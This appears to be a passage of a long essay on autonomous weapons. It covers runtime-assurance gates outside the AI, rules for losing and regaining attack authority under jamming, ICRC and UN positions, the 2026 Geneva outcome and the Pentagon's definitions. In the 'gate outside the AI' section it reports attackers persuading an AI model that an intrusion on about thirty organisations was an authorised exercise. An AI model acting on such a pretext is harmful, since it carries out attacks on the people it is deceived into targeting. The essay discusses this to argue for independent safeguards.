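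*Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2022) proposes RECITAL, a language that would put rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfers of authority into one information model. McDermott and Folds think these are usually communicated separately, and that this is a common cause of failure. Their examples are civilian. A Tesla driver who switches off the setting that asks for confirmation before a lane change transfers authority to the car, perhaps without thinking of it that way. The navigation app Waze can return some authority to the driver by reporting an accident ahead and letting the driver choose a new route.

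The intent behind the radar munition might be to silence the radar before friendly aircraft pass at three o'clock, while its authority is for one attack within forty minutes. If the commander cancels the flight, the attack no longer has a purpose, but the authority lasts until the forty minutes are up. A record combining intent and authority would let software withdraw the authority as soon as the purpose lapsed, provided the news reached the munition. During link loss the news can't reach it, so the only safeguard left is an early expiry time.

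RECITAL is a concept with a prototype interface, and the navy has not standardised anything like it. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Developing a Framework for Unmanned Autonomous Vehicle Collaborative Autonomy*, Callahan (2025) found that the US Navy still had no unifying architecture for missions involving several unmanned vehicles. Callahan proposed one that breaks a mission into tasks for each vehicle, and tested it in whiteboard exercises.

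### A gate outside the AI model

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that written limits offer little protection if the software that proposes an attack also decides whether to allow it. He described an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and what a system does in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

Oktenli gives three reasons for the gap. First, if the system finishes an action before its supervisor can react, the commander answers for a decision that no person made. By that reasoning, a Level 3 weapon that outruns its supervisor is already at Level 4, even with a perfect link. Second, harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, which a check on each step would miss. Third, an enemy can defeat safeguards inside the AI. Oktenli's example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which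 attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion aimed at roughly thirty organisations. An enemy can't use words to mislead a munition's image recogniser, but a decoy or a coat of paint might have the same effect.

Oktenli therefore wants a separate mechanism, or gate, at the point of action, preferably tied to hardware that the AI does not control. The gate would treat the AI as a black box and decide only whether a proposed action may go ahead. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on such gates for robots and vehicles. The review was written for STATE16, a company that Or runs. It gives a gate five possible answers: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or refer it to a person. The last is unavailable when the link is down.

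The AI's confidence does not authorise it to act. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate should refuse the move however confident the model is. The worrying failure is a silent one, in which the robot's map is out of date, every component reports normal operation, and the robot drives into a pallet.

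A cautious gate checks the worst case that the evidence allows. In Or's notation, each limit k is a function c of the proposed action a and the situation s, and the action satisfies the limit when c is zero or less. The gate authorises the action only if

max c_k(a, s) ≤ 0

over every limit k and every situation s that is consistent with the sensor readings. Suppose the truck appears to be 60 metres inside the edge of the square. With satellite navigation the munition's position error is at most 20 metres, so in the worst case the truck is still 40 metres inside, c is −40, and the area limit permits the attack. If jamming pushes the error up to 80 metres, the truck could be 20 metres outside, c is +20, and the gate blocks the dive. The truck hasn't moved and the AI may be as confident as before.

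Different actions need different evidence. Oktenli develops this point in a later 2026 essay, also for the Modern War Institute. The entries below are invented examples that apply the idea to the radar munition.

| Action | Evidence required | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A position from satellites, or from matching the ground to a stored map | Fly a preset heading to the disposal point |
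| Track a vehicle | A working camera and a steady match from one frame to the next | Mark the last known position and search again |
| Attack | All of the above, a reliable identification, a worst-case position inside the square, time remaining, no earlier attack, and no other vehicle within a set distance | Keep tracking and do not attack |

Most failures remove only the last permission. If smoke hides the truck, the munition stops tracking and attacking it but can still navigate. It is more serious if the munition loses track of its own position, because the area limits depend on knowing where it is.

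When evidence or approval is missing, the gate should do nothing by default. Oktenli proposes that before a high-stakes action the system should pause for a fixed time and abort if authorisation has not arrived. The US directive similarly requires a system to end an engagement, or seek further operator input, when it can't complete the engagement within its limits. Oktenli also makes the approval requirement depend on the stakes. A system might reposition or gather sensor data by itself, but a munition attacking near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's express approval, so it could not carry out the strike during link loss.

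Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a warship's anti-missile gun waits for evidence that doesn't come, the missile hits the ship. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence under mass attack needs different rules from a loitering munition near civilians. Even for the munition, "do nothing" has to be defined as a physical action, because the munition can't stop in mid-air or pull out in the last part of a dive.

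### A simple monitor that can overrule a complex controller

Aircraft engineers have a well-developed method for enforcing physical limits, called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with an American F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted "two recover" three times over a working radio link, but the student could not respond. As the third call went out, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

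In that case the software overrode a person, but the same arrangement can override an AI. A complex primary controller proposes a command, and a much simpler monitor calculates whether it would take the aircraft somewhere it could not safely get out of. The command goes through unchanged unless it fails that check, in which case a backup controller replaces or adjusts it, ideally by as little as possible.

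The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit, and Hobbs and colleagues separate two sets of situations to show why. The constraint set contains every situation in which the aircraft is within its limits. The safe set contains only those from which it can stay within them from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver can stop it in time.

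For the munition, this determines how close it may fly to the edge of its square. If it heads straight at the boundary and then turns away, it needs a distance of about

d = vt + v² / (g tan φ)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it starts turning, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle at which it banks. At 40 metres per second, with half a second's delay and a 45-degree bank, d is about 183 metres. The monitor has to order the turn by then, although the munition is still well inside its permitted area. A dive has a similar point, below which the munition can no longer pull up. A person's power to cancel the attack ends there even when the link is perfect.

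The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module hands control to a verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe region. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its spread to flight control and spacecraft. It appeals for AI because engineers only have to verify the simple part of the system, and don't have to repeat that work each time someone retrains the complex part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using it alongside testing, because realistic learned systems can't yet be completely verified.

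The US Air Force is trying out related ideas on combat aircraft. *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes HAVE HOLIDAYS, an experiment in which the service installed an outside supplier's AI agent on the X-62, a modified fighter, to evaluate updated constraints meant to keep autonomous software within limits set by the operator. The article gives no results for the constraints themselves. The Air Force has also published design standards that separate mission software from the systems an aircraft needs to fly safely (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). That separation makes an independent monitor easier to fit.

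Runtime assurance suits some parts of an envelope much better than others. A short program can check position, height, time and the number of attacks. Checking that no civilians are nearby requires recognising them, which takes the same kind of learned software that the monitor was supposed to constrain. A second recogniser, trained differently and using another sensor, would help, but it would not be simple or easy to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the aircraft, so it no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently.

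### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Most of these mechanisms take permission away. Oktenli's later essay covers when the system should get it back. Suppose a munition has lost its link and its satellite position, and smoke is obscuring its camera's view. It correctly gives up permission to attack. Then the link comes back briefly, or a clean position arrives, or the camera holds a steady track for a few seconds. If the software handles recovery by reversing the steps it took on failure, it restores full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold.

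Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A system that regains authority too quickly can suffer from "permission flapping", switching back and forth between being allowed to attack and not. An enemy could cause this on purpose with short bursts of interference, which can require fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

Suppose the munition scores its evidence from 0 to 1 at regular intervals and needs a score of at least 0.8 to attack. The scores here are invented.

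| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Single threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three good readings to restore | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

With a single threshold, permission switches four times, at readings 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the munition could attack at reading 4, between two bad readings. If permission returns only after three good readings in a row, it switches twice, off at reading 3 and on at reading 8. But the munition then holds back at readings 4, 6 and 7, when the evidence was good enough.

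Waiting for three good readings in a row works well against random noise. If a corrupted picture has a one-in-five chance of looking good in any one reading, the chance of it looking good three times in a row is 0.2³, or 1 in 125, as long as the errors are independent. But a decoy that produces one good reading will probably produce three. Oktenli therefore lists other ways to regain permission, including independent corroboration and fresh input from an operator, and lets the mix depend on the mission.

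Another common remedy, called hysteresis, is to set the threshold for regaining permission above the one for losing it, as a thermostat does to stop a boiler constantly switching on and off. Oktenli's design for a small research rover, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, lowers the rover's authority when trust in its sensors falls below 0.6 and raises it only above 0.8. With these thresholds, the scores of 0.6 in the example above would not have removed permission. Scores of 0.5 would have removed it until the next 0.9, again causing four switches. Separate thresholds stop flapping caused by small wobbles, but large swings also require a waiting time, which the rover has.

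The rover also allows no more than two changes of level in any ten seconds. Taken literally, this rule could delay an urgent drop if two changes had just happened, so a weapon should apply such a rule only to increases. The rover's highest level is called "full autonomy", meaning that it needs no operator input while all its sensors are trusted. This is a much weaker sense than Level 5, because the rover has no weapons and automatically loses that freedom when trust falls.

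Some ordinary drones already don't return control to the pilot automatically when the link recovers. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a fixed-wing drone that has started its long failsafe action continues it after the radio signal returns, until the pilot selects another mode.

Oktenli also proposes tying each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the munition loses sight of a truck behind the barn and then picks up a truck on the other side, the permission to attack should not carry over, because it may be a different truck. The version numbers in Shajari's scheme for software agents similarly cancel orders approved under old conditions. Testers should try to defeat the recovery rule itself, using pulsed interference and brief clean intervals, and plot what the weapon had permission to do at each moment.

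Oktenli has built a mathematical version called the Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture (HMAA). It is one researcher's simulation, and no armed force is known to use it. *HMAA* (2026) calculates an authority score between 0 and 1 from the quality of the operator, confidence in the context, threat in the environment, and trust in the sensors. The score places the system in one of five tiers. Sensor trust multiplies the rest of the calculation, so if it falls to zero, authority does too, however good the operator is.

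The tests so far consist of ten fixed cases and many randomised simulations, with formal proof and hardware tests still to come. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) tests a drone version with four levels instead of five, running it 250 times in a browser. It changed level about 150 milliseconds after failures such as spoofing or radio loss. That time was measured on a simulated clock, so it doesn't show how quickly a real drone would react.

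A single score also fits poorly with the later essay. If tracking and attacking need different evidence, one number can't show which of them lacks it. A munition with an excellent camera but no way to determine its position might get a middling score, which would be too low for tracking and too high for attacking. The separate lists of evidence are the more convincing part of Oktenli's work.

### Whether jamming would create a safe zone

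The obvious objection to these rules is that an enemy who knows them will jam all the time. If a weapon loses permission to attack when its evidence is poor, a radar crew with a good jammer is safe from it.

Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission." Instead, Oktenli argues, the munition should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It may still be able to navigate, watch, keep tracking a target, move to a better position, relay data or return. It could still attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others.

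How well this answers the objection depends on what the enemy jams. Radio noise cuts the link but doesn't affect a camera. A Level 4 munition that can see the truck clearly and find its own position by matching the ground to a map still has the evidence it needs, so it is still allowed to attack. Jamming the link therefore protects the radar only from weapons at Levels 1 to 3. To stop the Level 4 munition, the enemy must also interfere with its view or navigation, using smoke, decoys or false signals.

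However, slow recovery makes it easier for an enemy to block permission to attack. If permission returns only after three good readings in a row, the enemy can block it indefinitely by spoiling one reading in three. With a single threshold, the same interference would block attacks only a third of the time. If ten good readings were required, the enemy would need to spoil only one in ten. A longer wait therefore gives more protection against a mistaken attack but also makes it easier for the enemy to stop a justified one. Adding evidence that the enemy finds hard to disturb, such as readings from a second type of sensor, is a better solution than changing the number of good readings required.

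The remaining permissions have some military value. A munition that can't attack may still record the radar's position and pass it to artillery once it flies clear of the jamming. But its battery is draining, and a truck-mounted radar can drive away. If the aircraft that the radar threatens are due within the munition's forty minutes, the radar crew only needs to keep the munition from attacking until they arrive.

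## The case for decisions that must stay with a person

If a munition loses its permission to attack, the radar may survive, and some people think that risk is worth accepting. They hold that a person must decide whether to use deadly force, however good the machine is and whatever the state of the link. In practice they defend two rather different rules.

The stricter rule would cap autonomy at Level 2 by requiring a person to approve every attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro stated it clearly in 2012, arguing that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless people have judged that force to be legitimate "in each and every case". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made a similar appeal in 2023: "Human control must be retained in life and death decisions"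 (UN News, 2023).

The ICRC's own proposal is looser than that sentence suggests. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons," states ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon covers Levels 3 to 5. A new treaty would ban weapons that target people directly, and weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC would allow the rest within these limits:

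- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.
- Their users must limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- They may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disarm itself.

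The last of these limits matters most at the edge because it can allow the use of a weapon that has lost its link. The ICRC would therefore permit some attacks at Level 4, which the stricter rule forbids.

| Weapon | Cap at Level 2 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition whose operator approves each attack | Allowed | Not covered, because a person intervenes before each attack |
| Warship's anti-missile guns in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | Forbidden | Allowed |
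| Radar munition out of contact, with lorries on the road | Forbidden | Forbidden, because civilians are present |
| The same munition over an uninhabited island | Forbidden | Allowed, if its effects are predictable and it can disarm itself |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Taken literally, the Level 2 cap would ban guns that navies have relied on for decades. Its defenders can exempt those guns because their targets are missiles, but then the rule is about killing people, which brings it somewhat closer to the ICRC's. Under the ICRC's rule, the unit hunting the radar might be able to redraw the square to exclude the road, unless the radar is parked beside it.

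The ban on unpredictable weapons could be much broader than it looks. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, although its reasoning is mostly about software that keeps learning after an attack has begun. The radar munition's recogniser uses machine learning, but engineers can freeze it before launch so that it stops learning. It may still make mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings. A treaty could ban most weapons that recognise targets by camera or only a few of them, depending on whether it followed the ICRC's broad wording or its narrower reasoning.

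### Dignity

The dignity argument concerns the people a weapon kills, including enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. On this view, whoever ends a life must be able to understand its worth and choose to spare it, and a machine that matches shapes to a target profile can do neither. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, holds that a machine "must never have the power to decide whether a human being survives".

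George Orwell described seeing a half-dressed enemy soldier run along a trench in the Spanish Civil War, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, though the shot would have been lawful. Rules of engagement don't require this kind of mercy, so a machine that followed its rules perfectly would have fired.

Critics answer that most killing in war has long been done without recognising the victim as an individual. A gunner who shells a map reference never sees the people there. If such killing violates human dignity, so does most artillery fire, and few supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want to outlaw artillery. Supporters can reply that the gunner at least chose to fire at that place at that moment. But a commander who sends an autonomous munition to a marked square for forty minutes has also chosen a place and a time, and the difference is one of degree.

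Crewed vehicles are also a problem for the argument. The attack on the radar truck will kill its crew, just as a drone that picked out infantry by their body heat would kill them. The ICRC would ban the drone but allow the attack on the truck. Türk wants to prohibit weapons that target people in practice as well as by design, which might rule out the attack on the truck, depending on how a treaty worded the ban.

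If machines came to kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, a ban based on dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. Its supporters can accept that, as many people accept a ban on torture even if torture would sometimes save lives, but they ought to say how many more deaths they would accept. The dignity argument is most convincing against weapons that target individual people, and gives much less reason to stop a machine from attacking an uncrewed radar.

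### Legal duties that depend on the moment

The ICRC's position paper makes a legal argument that does not depend on the ethical argument from dignity. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the facts at the time of the strike, and some of those can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it on a sensor. A civilian is a lawful target while stealing weapons from a base to help the enemy, but not while stealing them for profit. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender.

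An operator who approves an attack seconds beforehand can at least consider such things, but someone who launches a Level 4 munition cannot, because they don't yet know what it will hit. The ICRC regards each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Before launch, that person must therefore judge every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it operates. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits that leave few possible outcomes.

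A simple model shows why the time limit matters so much. If events that would change the legal answer happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose one such event happens every two hours on average, so λ is 0.5 per hour. The chance of at least one is about 0.14% during a ten-second dive and 28% over the munition's forty minutes, and over a week it is practically certain. The rate is invented, and it would be far lower in an empty desert than in a town.

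The argument is even stronger against weapons that target people. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise when people are surrendering or wounded could break that rule. The ICRC also thinks the legal duty to take precautions may already require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. Jamming can make that choice less feasible, so a force that expects to lose its links can more easily justify autonomy.

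Armies have always decided on attacks in advance, which is an obvious difficulty for the legal argument. A cruise missile may fly for an hour before it hits, and the law requires its user to act on what they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts most of this, which is why it would limit attacks on radars rather than forbid them. A radar remains a military object throughout the munition's flight. The legal argument therefore supports the ICRC's limits well but doesn't justify capping everything at Level 2.

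The argument also rests partly on the ICRC's claim that only people, not machines, can reliably read the context of a gesture. Better software could weaken that claim, and frightened soldiers misread gestures too. The dignity argument does not depend on that claim.

### Killing cannot be undone

Nobody can reverse a mistaken killing, so there is a strong case for a second look before a strike. Safety rules in other fields follow the same principle. For example, the ExxonMobil scheme for software agents normally requires approval for irreversible actions. A mistaken strike can also escalate a conflict. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned on 20 October 2026 that opaque AI systems raise the risk of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

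But holding fire can also be irreversible, as when a warship waits to fire on an incoming missile. The deciding factor is whether the force will get another chance.

Let p be the chance that the target is the wrong one, V the value of destroying the right one, and H the harm of destroying the wrong one. If the force waits for a person, it gets another chance at the right target with probability q. Assume, generously, that the person never makes a mistake. Attacking now is then better only if

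(1 − p)(1 − q)V > pH

If p is 5% and H is five times V, the right-hand side is 0.25V. For a radar truck that will probably still be there when the link returns (q = 0.8), the left-hand side is 0.19V, so the munition should wait. For an incoming missile, q is zero and the left-hand side is 0.95V, so the guns should fire.

Irreversibility therefore favours requiring a person's approval when delay does little harm, but in most of the difficult cases the harm from delay is significant. Many supporters of the dignity argument would refuse to do this calculation because it assigns a value to H. But a commander who has to choose between a munition that waits for approval and one that doesn't is also assigning a value to H, even if no one writes it down.

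### Who holds the position now

Guterres has used language that fits both versions. On 24 November 2026, the Secretary-General told the Security Council that there was no place for machines that select and kill targets without human intervention, and called for a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as Deeb (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*. If applied to every lethal attack, that would cap autonomy at Level 2. But eight days earlier he had asked the Geneva conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which is closer to the ICRC's plan. In their joint appeal of August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric drew the moral red line at "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", which a weapon that attacks an uncrewed radar would not cross.

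In October, Geiss asked journalists, "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" Geiss also thinks AI is "crowding out" human decisions in intelligence and target identification, and others have the same worry about agents built on language models. Geiss did not say at what level autonomy should stop. Pope Leo XIV has urged quick action, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants prohibitions on autonomous weapons that attack people.

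Many governments have renounced "fully autonomous" weapons, but some of these promises are narrow. France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the French defence ministry's ethics committee described in 2021 as able to change their own rules of operation and act outside the framework that people gave them. It has kept the option of partially autonomous lethal weapons, whose software may help to identify and engage targets while commanders set the mission and its limits. The renunciation therefore covers Level 5 but doesn't clearly exclude Level 4, so it could be lawful for France to build the munition that searches for the radar inside its square.

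Britain said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that lack meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. That involvement can include programming the limits before launch, so Britain's position is also compatible with Level 4. China's five-part definition is narrower than either. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama want firmer rules and have led the push for a binding treaty.

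### Public opinion in nine countries

Campaigners often say that the public is on their side, and a survey partly supports that claim. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, questioned 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, after the researchers had registered their predictions.

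Respondents judged six uses of military AI, three involving lethal force and three not. In each group, the AI supported decisions in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted autonomously in the third. Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries.

Rejecting lethal autonomy on principle mattered mainly for support of the fully autonomous lethal use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected people with that view to be less supportive of military AI in general. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw greater risks in AI were, to the researchers' surprise, more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not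 do without it.

Ranking last in all nine countries is a robust result, given how much their politics and alliances differ. But a use can rank last and still have many supporters. The survey defines "fully autonomous" as the AI acting without a person authorising or overseeing it in real time, which covers both Level 4 and Level 5. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether people would object as much to a munition that may attack one radar inside a marked square as to one with no limits.

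### What Geneva decided

In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but by August 2026 they were asking for negotiations to begin. The opportunity to begin them was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November. The convention has 128 member states. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems had already agreed on elements of an instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

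The conference ended on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and which weapons it would prohibit, so neither the ban on targeting people nor a Level 2 cap is a rule yet.

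The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. It also cited its 2024 paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Under the convention's consensus rule, a single opponent can block a treaty.

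Supporters were far more numerous. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though being open to talks is a weaker commitment than wanting a treaty. In December 2023, 152 states had voted for a General Assembly resolution affirming that such weapons must respect the law of war, a principle even Russia says it accepts. Four states voted against it and 11 abstained.

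Reactions to the Geneva outcome varied with what people had hoped for. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could be seen as falling short. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that one diplomat from a country that wanted new laws found the result "disappointing" but thought it could have been much worse.

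Land mines are probably a closer precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons than blinding lasers, the example that gives the ICRC hope. States agreed to ban blinding lasers under the same convention before anyone had used them widely, but those weapons were easy to give up because armies had other ways to do the job. Few armies now have a good substitute for a munition that keeps working under jamming. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the consensus process and wrote their own treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, so states may abandon even a successful ban when a neighbour threatens them.

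### Developers who withhold their models

Some AI companies have set their own limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a statement from Anthropic that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It also quotes a claim that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise that OpenAI then accepted.

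Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is based on reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that such weapons, which choose and attack targets with nobody in the loop, might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough for them. His description includes Level 4. Unlike Asaro's objection, which is based on dignity, this one could disappear as the models improve.

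In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, OpenAI says that under its agreement with the Pentagon it will provide its models only through the cloud. It will not put them on edge devices, where they might be used in autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board. Keeping the model in a data centre also lets OpenAI run its own filters and check how the Pentagon is using it.

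The cloud restriction rules out the munition in the example, which could not consult a cloud model once its link had gone. It is less effective against a model in a data centre that directs a weapon for as long as the link lasts, or draws up a list of targets before launch. OpenAI says that it forbids any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract clause it quotes bars the model from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires it, the only remaining safeguards are the cloud restriction, the filters and OpenAI's own staff.

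The limits that AI developers set also matter less for simple weapons. The recogniser in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia ran on a cheap civilian module, and no large AI company had to agree to supply it.

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

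The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The court did not decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The majority's reasoning could cause problems for other developers, since OpenAI's promise to keep its models away from autonomous weapons also depends on retaining control of them once the Pentagon is using them.

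## The case for limits set in advance, and United States policy

The Pentagon, Anthropic's opponent in that case, has people decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Its policy lets the weapon act inside those limits when nobody can reach it, and does not require a person to approve every attack. Supporters of this approach say that Level 4 weapons can be lawful and that armed forces do not need Level 5.

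### Judgement before launch

The commander makes several decisions about using force before the radar munition takes off. The commander chooses a weapon that searches for radar trucks over one that homes on any warm engine, draws the square, allows forty minutes and permits one attack. If reconnaissance shows that lorries mostly use the road by day, the commander can delay the launch until two in the morning. Supporters of limits set in advance count these decisions as a good kind of human judgement, since the commander knows what the operation is for and has time to consult a lawyer.

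The limits also reduce mistakes by an amount that a commander can estimate. The expected number of times the munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a radar truck is roughly

M = r × A × T × f

where r is the number of similar-looking vehicles that appear per square kilometre per hour, A the area, T the time, and f the chance that the software gets any one of them wrong. Suppose r is 0.5 and f is 1%. A search of 25 square kilometres for forty minutes gives about 0.08 mistakes, or one in every twelve missions. A search of 4 square kilometres for twenty minutes gives 0.007, or one in 150, with exactly the same software. These figures are invented, and a real commander may have only a vague idea of r and f over unfamiliar ground. The limits also can't stop a bus from pulling up beside a real radar, although a shorter search leaves less time for that to happen.

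The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and it sets no maximum interval between their decision and the impact. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that turned toward loud propellers, and crews dived and went quiet after firing so that the torpedo would not turn toward them. The captain chose the time, the direction and an area of sea containing a convoy, and the torpedo then steered itself to a target. That campaign was not a model of lawful conduct, but navies have kept homing torpedoes in service since.

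By the same reasoning, a commander gains little from a weapon that can change its own limits. If forty minutes is too short, the next order can allow sixty. Level 5 helps only in situations that nobody foresaw, such as when the radar truck drives 300 metres outside the square and the munition could follow it. Even then, most commanders would probably rather lose the radar than let the munition leave the square, because friendly troops in the next valley are relying on it to stay inside.

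### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the department first issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The directive has no "fully autonomous" category, and its definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers Levels 3, 4 and 5.

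A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category is close to Level 2, but it includes "fire and forget" missiles, which the operator may be unable to call back. A semi-autonomous weapon therefore doesn't become autonomous when it loses its link, if a person had already chosen the target.

A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is too general. The same munition could therefore be semi-autonomous in one use and autonomous in another. If an operator spots a radar truck in an aerial photograph and sends the munition to hit that truck, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator knows only that a radar is somewhere in an area of farmland and the munition searches for anything that matches a radar,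 it is autonomous.

Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the rewrite removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition still means the same thing, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

One definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend, so a munition that can choose its own targets, but whose operators are forbidden to let it, seems to fit both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. When Pentagon officials decide whether a weapon needs special approval, they now count it as autonomous if it has any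 mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A capability that nobody intends to use doesn't count, so the classification still depends partly on intentions.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

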